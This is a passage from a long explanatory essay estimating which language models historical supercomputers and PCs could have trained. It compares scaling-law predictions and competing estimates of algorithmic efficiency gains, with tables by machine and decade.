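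Even inside its range, the formula is only approximate. It treats the effects of model size and text as independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact. In its experiments, the standard formula was accurate in the middle of the range and off by several percent where a model had far too much or too little text for its size. Predictions for runs well beyond those the formula was fitted to were off by an average of 2.5% on one set of models and 5.2% on another. The models in the table above have a balanced ratio of text to size, where the formula is more accurate. But a 5% error in the loss would be enough to obscure the difference between Roadrunner and BlueGene/L.

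### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The estimate that BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days depends on how much compute GPT-2 took, which OpenAI did not publish. Dynomight collected four estimates. An unsourced claim that training took two days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips implies 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A formula based on GPT-2's size and training text gives 1.9 × 10²⁰, but assumes one pass through the text, when training took several. DeepMind used about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a model of the same size on 14 times as much text. The last estimate, from Sevilla and colleagues, is also 2.5 × 10²¹. Dynomight settled on 10²¹, a round number inside this range.

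Karpathy has since written, in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, that GPT-2 was trained on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, compared with 12,288 in the claim about 256 chips. He based this on a Reddit thread and an online description of the model. If the chips ran at the same speed in both accounts, training GPT-2 took about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At 30% utilisation, BlueGene/L would have done 8.4 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second. Dividing each estimate by this speed gives the training time:

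| Basis of the estimate | GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | Time on BlueGene/L at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the text | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 26 days |
| 32 chips for 168 hours | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 48 days |
| Dynomight's round number | 10²¹ | 138 days |
| The two highest estimates | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 344 days |

Even at the lower utilisation and on the highest estimate for GPT-2, BlueGene/L could have trained the model within a year.

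But copying GPT-2's training run would have been a poor use of the machine. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) reports matching GPT-2's average test score with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. BlueGene/L could have done that much arithmetic in five or six days. The Earth Simulator would have needed about six weeks in 2002, and ASCI Red about four years, starting in 1997. Part of this reduction in compute comes from training on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a large language model helped to choose. A team in 2002 would have had neither those pages nor the model, so it would probably have needed more compute to get the same score.

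### What models with similar budgets can do

We can't tell from a predicted loss of 2.4 whether a model can answer a question or hold a conversation. The best guide is real models trained with about the same amount of compute. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, as long as they learned from the same data. But they also cite earlier work in which only 39% of individual tasks improved predictably as models grew.

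The condition about data matters because a lower loss on different text may not mean a more capable model. In March 2026, *nanochat* switched from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, a collection from Nvidia, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The loss per byte of text also fell, from 0.746 to 0.719, but the test score went from 0.260 to 0.257.

The smallest models that write coherent English are probably those of the TinyStories project, which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft published in 2023. They trained models on short stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than ten million parameters learned to write consistent, almost perfectly grammatical stories several paragraphs long. Training a model with eight million parameters on 500 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That would have taken 16 years on a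 Cray-1, nearly four years on a PC from 2001, or about two weeks on a CM-5.

TinyStories depends heavily on later technology, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. A model of the same size trained on newspapers or novels would be much worse, since its few parameters would have to cover a far larger vocabulary and many more subjects. People in the 1970s could in principle have written millions of simple stories themselves, but it would have been an enormous job, and they would have had no reason to expect it to work.

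For the CM-5, the closest comparison is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 on web text, about what the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reaches. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Eight H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 1.43 minutes would do about 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a real run probably does about half that. A CM-5 would have needed 7 to 15 months to do this much computation.

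This comparison is fairer to the old machine than TinyStories is, because the contest uses FineWeb, a set of ordinary web pages that its makers filtered mainly with fixed rules. The result is also better than the loss of 3.7 that the formula gives for the CM-5, although the text and vocabulary differ and the contestants had several more years of improvements to use. Models at this level write grammatical sentences and can keep to a subject for a few lines, but then they drift or repeat themselves, and their facts are unreliable. A CM-5 could probably have produced something similar in 1993, given the text and well-tuned instructions.

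A model can be useful without writing well. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words, and developers mostly used it as a starting point for programs that classify or compare texts. Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland tried to match it in one day on a single gaming graphics card of the same period. According to *24 Hours on an Old Consumer GPU*, a day on the card provided 1/136 of the compute used to train BERT. Even at its full rated speed, the card could do about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day, slightly less than ASCI Red could do in a year at 30% utilisation.

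Their model scored 78.3% on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored 80.9%, but its original design reached only 52.0% when trained on the same small budget as their model. The researchers filtered their text with a simple rule about how many tokens a document produces for its length, and didn't need a stronger model to write or grade it. This is good evidence that ASCI Red could have trained a useful text classifier in 1997. Its users would have needed a few thousand labelled examples for each task, which people could have prepared by hand.

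The Earth Simulator's compute budget was about eight times what nanochat needs to match GPT-2, which leaves a lot of room for worse training text. Karpathy thought the nanochat model had "pretty decent knowledge" from how it completed simple factual sentences. After further training as an assistant, it can chat, write short poems and explain why the sky is blue. He says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener.

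BlueGene/L had about as much compute as OpenAI used to train one of the smaller GPT-3 models. That model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI tested it on LAMBADA, where a program has to use the whole of a passage to guess its last word. It got 63.6% right without any examples, compared with 76.2% for the full GPT-3. OpenAI didn't yet have stronger language models to write the training text, so knowledge from such models did not raise the score. The BlueGene/L model would probably have done somewhat better, because 1.3 billion parameters is far too few for 300 billion tokens if the only aim is the lowest loss for the compute.

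The closest counterpart to a model trained on Titan is GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25% and experts average about 90%. Chinchilla scored 67.6%, but training it took more than three times the computation Titan could have done in a year. With the methods of 2022, a year on Titan would probably have produced a model that scored between the two. Its predicted loss is similar to GPT-3's, so if loss is a good guide, its score would have been nearer to GPT-3's.

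With the methods of 2025, the result might have been much better. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, and finds that the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU with the same training compute. Some of that improvement, though, would not have been available in 2012. OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-oss-20b, but Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress in efficiency to better data, including text written by stronger models. GPT-3 is therefore the safer comparison for Titan, and gpt-oss-20b is closer to an upper limit.

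### Chatting and reasoning on slow machines

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, takes little extra compute. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the first version of nanochat, which had 561 million parameters, was post-trained on 568,000 examples of conversations and exam questions, and then on another 21,400. If the examples average 500 tokens, they total about 300 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the main training would have used 11 billion, so post-training would add less than 3% to the training compute.

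Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have a large effect on what the model can do. *nanochat d24* describes a version that someone trained on a single graphics card. That model solved 0% of grade-school maths problems after the main training, 10.2% after fine-tuning on examples and 16.5% after reinforcement learning. On a test of spelling words and counting their letters, its score rose from 0% to 79.7% and then 87.1% over the same stages.

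People could have written much of this material in any decade, and they did write the roughly 8,000 maths problems with worked solutions. But 460,000 of the 568,000 examples come from SmolTalk, a collection of conversations produced mostly by stronger models. A team in 2002 would have had to pay people to write conversations instead, and would probably have ended up with far fewer.

The maths scores also suggest why long reasoning would have done little for the models trained on most of these machines. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already gets right some of the time, and the nanochat model solved none of the problems after its main training. It first had to be fine-tuned on worked solutions, and even then the finished model got five out of six problems wrong. A CM-5 model, with a small fraction of the training compute, would probably have gained almost nothing from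 long reasoning. A BlueGene/L model could plausibly have improved somewhat on simple arithmetic and logic. Titan's model would have been the first with a good chance of gaining a lot.

Speed would have been less of a problem for the machines that trained the models. A supercomputer that trained a model for a year could spend the next year generating three times as much text as the model was trained on. That is about 7 tokens per second for the Cray-1, 130 for the CM-5, and 70,000 for Titan. A parallel machine reaches such rates only by working on many replies at once, because it must generate each reply one token at a time. If a thousand people shared Titan, each could receive about 70 tokens per second, so a reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take a little over two minutes.

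Home users would have had to wait much longer. A PC from 2001 running the ASCI Red model would have taken 0.85 seconds to do the 580 million FLOP needed for each token, at the speed Dongarra measured for a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4. An answer of 100 tokens would have taken about a minute and a half, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning nearly two and a half hours. On a 133 MHz Pentium from the mid-1990s, the short answer would have taken 50 minutes and the long one three and a half days, even if the parameters had fitted in memory.

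### Capabilities by decade

The table below assumes a year of training at 30% utilisation, suitable text and full instructions for modern methods, including well-tuned settings. Supercomputers of the 1980s fell between the Cray-1 and the CM-5, so their models would have had between 4 million and 70 million parameters. The descriptions for the Cray-1 and the early PCs are the least certain because they are based on the fewest comparable models.

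| Decade | Machine and budget (FLOP) | Parameters | Nearest modern comparison | What the model could probably have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Cray-1, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 million | TinyStories models, which took about 16 times the compute and used text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Write short, simple sentences on a narrow range of subjects |
| 1980s | IBM PC with a maths chip, 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 30,000 | Karpathy's name generator | Invent plausible names and words |
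| 1990s | PC with a 133 MHz Pentium, 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 million | Between the name generator and TinyStories | Write phrases from a small vocabulary |
| 1990s | CM-5, 5.7 × 10¹⁷ | 69 million | NanoGPT speedrun, at the level of the smallest GPT-2 | Write grammatical text that soon loses its thread |
| 1990s | ASCI Red, 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 290 million | Geiping and Goldstein's version of BERT, 78.3% on GLUE | Classify and compare texts well after fine-tuning; write better than the CM-5 model |
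| 2000s | PC with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7.3 million | TinyStories models, with about four times the compute | Write very simple stories, given suitable text |
| 2000s | Earth Simulator, 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 billion | nanochat, which matches GPT-2 with 4 × 10¹⁹ | Match or beat GPT-2; chat simply, with many mistakes |
| 2000s | BlueGene/L, 2.7 × 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 family, 63.6% on LAMBADA | Write fluent passages, answer common factual questions and pick up simple tasks from examples |
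| 2010s | PC with a GTX 580, 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 350 million | The same version of BERT | About the same as the ASCI Red model |
| 2010s | Titan, 1.7 × 10²³ | 38 billion | GPT-3, 43.9% on MMLU; gpt-oss-20b as an upper limit | Draft, summarise and translate text, and work as a general assistant after post-training |

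## How fast training has become more efficient

The estimates so far start from the compute an old machine could supply and use a scaling law to predict the model it could have trained. We can also start from a known model and ask how much compute developers would need to match it today. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. If methods have since become a thousand times more efficient, 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP would now be enough. The Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from 2002, could have done that much in a year, so it could have trained a model as good as GPT-3 with today's methods.

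This approach needs an estimate of how much more efficient training has become, but not a scaling law. Estimates of the gain range from about 1.1 to 60 times a year. Researchers usually call the gain algorithmic progress, although most estimates also count improvements in the training text. They express it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old methods need to match the new ones.

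### Two ways to measure the gain

Ideally, researchers would train models of many sizes with each year's methods and compare the results. This would be very expensive for large models, so most estimates rely on records of models that developers trained for other reasons.

In the simpler approach, a researcher picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, plots their compute against their release dates, and draws a line through the points. If the lowest compute was 10²³ FLOP in January 2022 and 10²² FLOP in January 2024, the compute required fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

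Few models set such records, so the result can depend heavily on the chosen score. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 language model, halved every 14.9 months. For GPT-2, released the same year, it halved every 5.9 months. The spread is even wider for image classifiers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%. The second figure would mean a 250,000-fold efficiency gain in a year.

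The other approach uses all the models, including those that set no records, and adds time to the scaling law:

L = A / (N × e^(aT))^α + B / (D × e^(bT))^β

T is the model's release date, counted in years from some starting point. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods increase the effect of each parameter and each token on the loss. If b is 0.9, for example, one token lowers the loss as much as 2.5 tokens did a year earlier. A program searches for the constants that best reproduce the losses of all the models at once. When two models have the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, but the later one has a lower loss, the fit attributes the difference to time.

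### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

The best-known figure comes from this second approach. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, with their losses on two sets of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits E, the perfect model's loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate it, but including it barely changed the result.

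In the best fit, a is about 0.06 a year and b about 0.9. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At the median, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Neither rate is reliably different from zero on its own, so the data cannot show whether the savings came from parameters or from text.

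Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. If the compute needed for training halved every 8.4 months, the gain over those nine years would be only about 7,400-fold. The larger figure requires a halving time of 7.5 months, which is closer to the median of 7.8 months that the researchers got by pooling their ten best versions of the formula. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any actual models in their data.

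Over the same period, training compute grew about a million-fold. To measure each change's contribution, Ho and colleagues estimated how much it would have lowered the loss, averaged over every order in which the changes could have come. Larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. The share was 81% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3.

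The Transformer made training about 7.2 times as efficient (interval 3.3 to 46), which is roughly a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Part of the rest may have come from longer contexts, which let models see more text at once. A rough calculation in the same paper suggests that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress. A model on an old computer would have had a short context, so it would have missed some of this gain.

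The estimate has since become more uncertain. Epoch AI reports that, with updated data, the 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The economist Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

### Differences between laboratories

Whitfill's more serious objection, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), is that the formula itself assumes everyone training a model on a given date had equally good methods. Whitfill points out that laboratories' methods differ in quality, and that this quality probably affects how much compute and text they use.

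If the best-funded laboratories used the most text and also had the best methods, the fit would attribute their models' low losses entirely to the text and overstate how much extra text helps. The estimated yearly gain would then be too low, because the fit calculates it by dividing the improvement over time by the improvement from extra text. The estimate would be too high if laboratories with better methods stopped at a modest amount of text because they were already ahead.

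Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and amounts of text in the original data. With a true rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when better methods were paired with more text, and 93% when they were paired with less. The sizes of these errors depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and nobody knows how much they actually do.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The fit gave an exponent of 0.04 for text, whereas controlled experiments, which hold the methods fixed, gave about 0.37. If the experimental value is right, the rate is too high by a factor of about nine, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of only 1.1 a year. But Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of their data explains the difference. Most of their models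 with known compute took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over that range scaling laws with quite different exponents look much alike.

One way to reduce the problem is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score, so Whitfill was right to doubt that everyone's methods were equally good. All developers shared a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency between the first and last parts of the period, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the original estimate.

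This makes a ninefold error look unlikely for recent years, but does not rule one out. Even after adjusting for developer and date, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If developers tend to use their best methods on their largest or smallest models, the estimate is still biased.

### Catching up since 2023

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median gain in efficiency was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57 times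 a year.

The individual lines differ enormously. At an index score of 50, the gain was 2.1 times a year, based on two models, while at 45 it was 30,000 times a year. The line at 45 starts with Grok 3, which took a lot of compute to train. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, though methods had not improved tenfold in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B, were largely responsible for the overall result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

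Other features of the data probably make progress look faster. Later models may have been tuned to do well on the tests, and many reason at length before answering, which raises their scores without adding to the training compute counted here. Scher's own overall estimate was a 20-fold gain in training efficiency per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The catch-up rate measures how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. They can do this by distilling the stronger model or by copying an approach they know will work. A 1990s team with a modern textbook could have copied the approach but would have had no stronger model to distill, so the rate is too high for the historical question, even if it is right for 2025.

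In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess was that training efficiency, including post-training, improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year, and the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which he co-wrote, gave 6. Ho was uneasy about his own estimate because it implies that methods became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not very different.

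No single rate is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper from August, gives 3 to 60 times. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used the halving time of 8.4 months.

### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the usual figures are misleading about what has improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the shift to compute-optimal training, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He groups the other advances separately: longer contexts, software tuned to particular chips, better training text, and changes such as reasoning that are hard to express as savings in compute.

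He argues that the halving time of about eight months is largely an artefact of the method. Suppose the Transformer was 10 times as efficient as the LSTM, the leading design before it, at the scale of 2018, and 100 times at the scale of 2025. If developers had adopted it in 2018 and then only built larger versions, the method would have recorded another tenfold gain by 2025, even though nobody had improved the design. In experiments that support this account, Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the 22,000-fold gain to changes that help more at larger scales.

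*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to the Solow residual, the growth in economic output that capital and labour do not explain. An estimate of algorithmic progress likewise includes every improvement that compute does not explain.

One commenter replied that the method does not necessarily lead to this mistake, because developers trained models of many sizes after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate progress over time from the effect of size. Ho has since accepted that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few changes. However, he notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains that more easily.

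Other replies concerned the size of Byrnes's estimates. A commenter listed many techniques used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the experiments had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which may double efficiency by itself. Gundlach answered that the experiments covered only methods introduced by mid-2023, as did the study they were meant to explain. Byrnes raised his estimate for the core method from a three- to fivefold gain to a tenfold one. The same commenter showed that chip utilisation in large training runs had stayed between about 30% and 55% since 2019, and Byrnes accepted that better software had not made chips much more productive overall. As clusters grow, engineers have to work hard just to keep utilisation from falling.

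He also tried to explain why matching GPT-2 with Karpathy's nanochat costs 600 times less than training GPT-2 did. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to tuning the software, 5 to better learning methods and 8 to better text. The last two could also have helped an old computer. Together they give a 40-fold gain, or 1.7 times a year over seven years. Better learning methods alone give 1.26 times a year.

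The NanoGPT speedrun gives a similar figure for small models. It fixes the training text and, roughly, the size of the model, so most of the progress must come from better methods. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that efficiency grew 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026, or 2.2 times a year if improvements in the text and how developers use it are included. Some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only on small models, but a CM-5 could have trained only small models anyway.

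### Dividing GPT-3's training compute by the gain

GPT-3 shows how much the choice of rate matters. It was released in mid-2020, about six and a half years before the end of 2026. The table below compounds each rate over that period and divides GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the result. It then lists the earliest of the supercomputers considered above that could have done the remaining arithmetic in a year at 30% utilisation. The last column gives the size of model that this much compute would train at 20 tokens per parameter.

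| Gain per year | Basis | Total gain | Compute needed (FLOP) | Earliest machine | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Whitfill's ninefold correction | 2 | 1.5 × 10²³ | Titan, 2012 | 36 billion |
| 1.6 | Gundlach, speedrun | 21 | 1.5 × 10²² | Titan, 2012 | 11 billion |
| 2.7 | Ho and colleagues | 620 | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 2 billion |
| 10 | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 3.2 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | CM-5, 1993 | 29 million |
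| 16 | Scher, median | 67 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | CM-5, 1993 | 6.2 million |
| 57 | Scher, weighted average | 260 billion | 1.2 × 10¹² | Cray-1, 1976 | 100,000 |

The answers span 36 years, depending on the yearly rate of efficiency improvement used. At the highest rate, a Cray-1 could have trained a model to match GPT-3 in about seven hours. Ho's 80% range alone gives answers from the Cray-1 to Roadrunner in 2008. The range is this wide because an error in the yearly rate compounds, so doubling the rate divides the computation needed by about 90.

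The lower rows of the table are not credible. A model with 100,000 parameters would fit in 200 kilobytes, which is far too little to hold the knowledge GPT-3 uses to answer exam questions. If training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a CM-5 could have matched GPT-3 in about two months, but judging by the speedrun, it would have reached only the level of the smallest GPT-2 after a full year.

GPT-2 allows a more direct check, because Karpathy's nanochat has matched it with modern methods. If efficiency improved 2.7 times a year, matching GPT-2 after seven years should take about 1,000 times less compute, and at 10 times a year, ten million times less. Nanochat used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 9 to 63 times less than the 3.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP given for the original run. That is an improvement of only 1.4 to 1.8 times a year. Karpathy was not trying to find the smallest possible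 amount of compute, and he compared test scores, not losses. Even so, the rate of 2.7 could be right only if GPT-2 could be matched with at least 16 times less compute than he used.

The long-run rates come mostly from models much larger than an old computer could have trained, but the division assumes that the same gains apply at every size. Ho and colleagues warned that their results give no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones. They added that recent improvements might bring little or no benefit at small scales.

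## Why efficiency gains are smaller on small computers

If better methods save proportionally more computation on large training runs than on small ones, gains measured on models of GPT-3's size overstate how much those methods would have helped on a Cray-1.

To allow for this, we can treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If a model trained with the old method reaches a certain loss using compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C). For example, if f(C) is 10 when C is 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method needs 10¹⁷ FLOP. In the estimates of yearly progress, f(C) depends on the date but not on C.

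### How a steeper curve makes the gain grow

As training compute rises, loss falls along a curve towards a floor, E, which is the loss of a perfect model. Here are two invented methods with the same floor:

Old method: L = E + 4 × (C / 10¹⁵)^−0.06

New method: L = E + 4 × (C / 10¹⁵)^−0.09

With 10¹⁵ FLOP, both methods end up 4 above the floor. With 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old method ends up 2.64 above it, because 1,000^−0.06 is 0.66. The new method reaches the same point with 10¹⁷ FLOP, because 100^−0.09 is also 0.66. It needs a tenth of the compute, so f(10¹⁸) is 10. The same calculation gives f(10²¹) = 100. Each thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times larger, even though the new method hasn't changed.

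For any two curves of this kind, with losses of E + a/C^α for the old method and E + b/C^β for the new one, the gain is:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the new method's curve is steeper, so the gain shrinks as compute falls, until the new method is worse than the old one. In the example, this happens below 10¹⁵ FLOP. The new method would need ten times as much compute to match what the old one does with 10¹² FLOP.

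A phrase like "the gain at 10²¹ FLOP" can therefore mean two things. If the old method uses 10²¹ FLOP, the new one needs only 10¹⁹ to match it, a gain of 100. But if the new method uses 10²¹ FLOP, the old one would need 10²⁴ to match it, a gain of 1,000. The larger figure is the relevant one for a machine of fixed size running modern methods, because it is how many times bigger a computer the old method would have needed to get the same result.

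### Measuring the gains on small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models to find out which improvements have steeper curves. Their "modern" Transformer uses the standard features of recent models. Their "retro" Transformer replaces four of these with versions closer to the design of 2017:

- the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies to numbers between its layers
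- normalisation, which keeps those numbers within a steady range
- the method of encoding each token's position
- the schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training

The third model is an LSTM, which reads one token at a time and updates its memory after each one. It has one layer, and most of its settings come from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs.

The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. These sizes suit the historical question because the best model for a year of training on the Cray-1 had about 3.5 million parameters. All the models learned from C4, a collection of web pages. For each design, the researchers tried eight learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, at each of eleven network widths. They then fitted a trend to the best runs.

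They also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to measure its contribution. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalising before each layer instead of after it made training 1.87 times as efficient. The newer way of encoding positions made it 1.44 times as efficient and the newer activation function 1.17 times, while the choice of schedule made a difference of less than 5%. AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, was 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, an older and simpler method.

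Multiplying these individual gains together suggests that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves put the figure at only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring the gains individually to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car was not built for it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The 1.33 figure is not very precise, though, since they got 2.7 when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

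The LSTM comparison gave a similar result. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. At a loss of 4.4, it was 29 times as efficient. Models with either loss are still weak. A loss of 5.3 is about the uncertainty of a choice among 200 equally likely tokens, and 4.4 is a choice among about 80, compared with about 27 for the smallest GPT-2.

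### From LSTMs to Transformers

The advantage grows because the two designs have different slopes. The fitted curves are:

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the four later changes help by a similar factor at every scale. Switching between SGD and AdamW also barely changed the exponent. Of the designs and training methods the researchers tested, only the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed it much.

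Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what notable models used in 2023. They estimate that 2023 methods were 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and training text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave an efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold at about 10²³ FLOP, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold.

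The figure of 3,360 applies when the modern model uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If an LSTM used that much instead, the fitted curves imply that a modern Transformer could match it with about 360 times less compute.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Balancing parameters and text better also saves more on large runs, but for a different reason. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues restate this advice as a rule that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow at about the same rate, so the two recommendations move further apart as compute grows. Later studies traced the error in the 2020 advice to the small size of the models, to leaving the token table out of the parameter count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

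For ASCI Red's yearly budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older rule gives a model with 270 million parameters trained on 6.2 billion tokens. The newer rule gives 290 million and 5.8 billion, so the correction would have helped almost not at all in 1997. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule gives 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens, but about 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens would be better. The rules also diverge below ASCI Red's budget. For the Cray-1, the older rule gives about 430,000 parameters and the newer one gives 3.5 million, but neither is reliable at that scale.

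The factor of 3.7 is probably too high. It was calculated from coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published and Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected coefficients give a factor of about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the old advice until 2022, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

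Building larger models can look like inventing better methods, as Byrnes points out, but only in some comparisons. In the invented example, a laboratory that keeps using the new method but raises its compute from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP goes from 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as the old method. A comparison with the laboratory's own earlier models would show no improvement in methods, because those models used the same one.

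Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their fitted curves. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. They assume that these models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, and that training compute grows at its historical rate of about 4.1 times a year. Efficiency then grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer.

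Part of the efficiency gain depends on compute growing, so a computer of fixed size would miss it. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. By this estimate, a 1990s laboratory that already had the Transformer would have gained little from later improvements to the design.

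### Tests with nanoGPT

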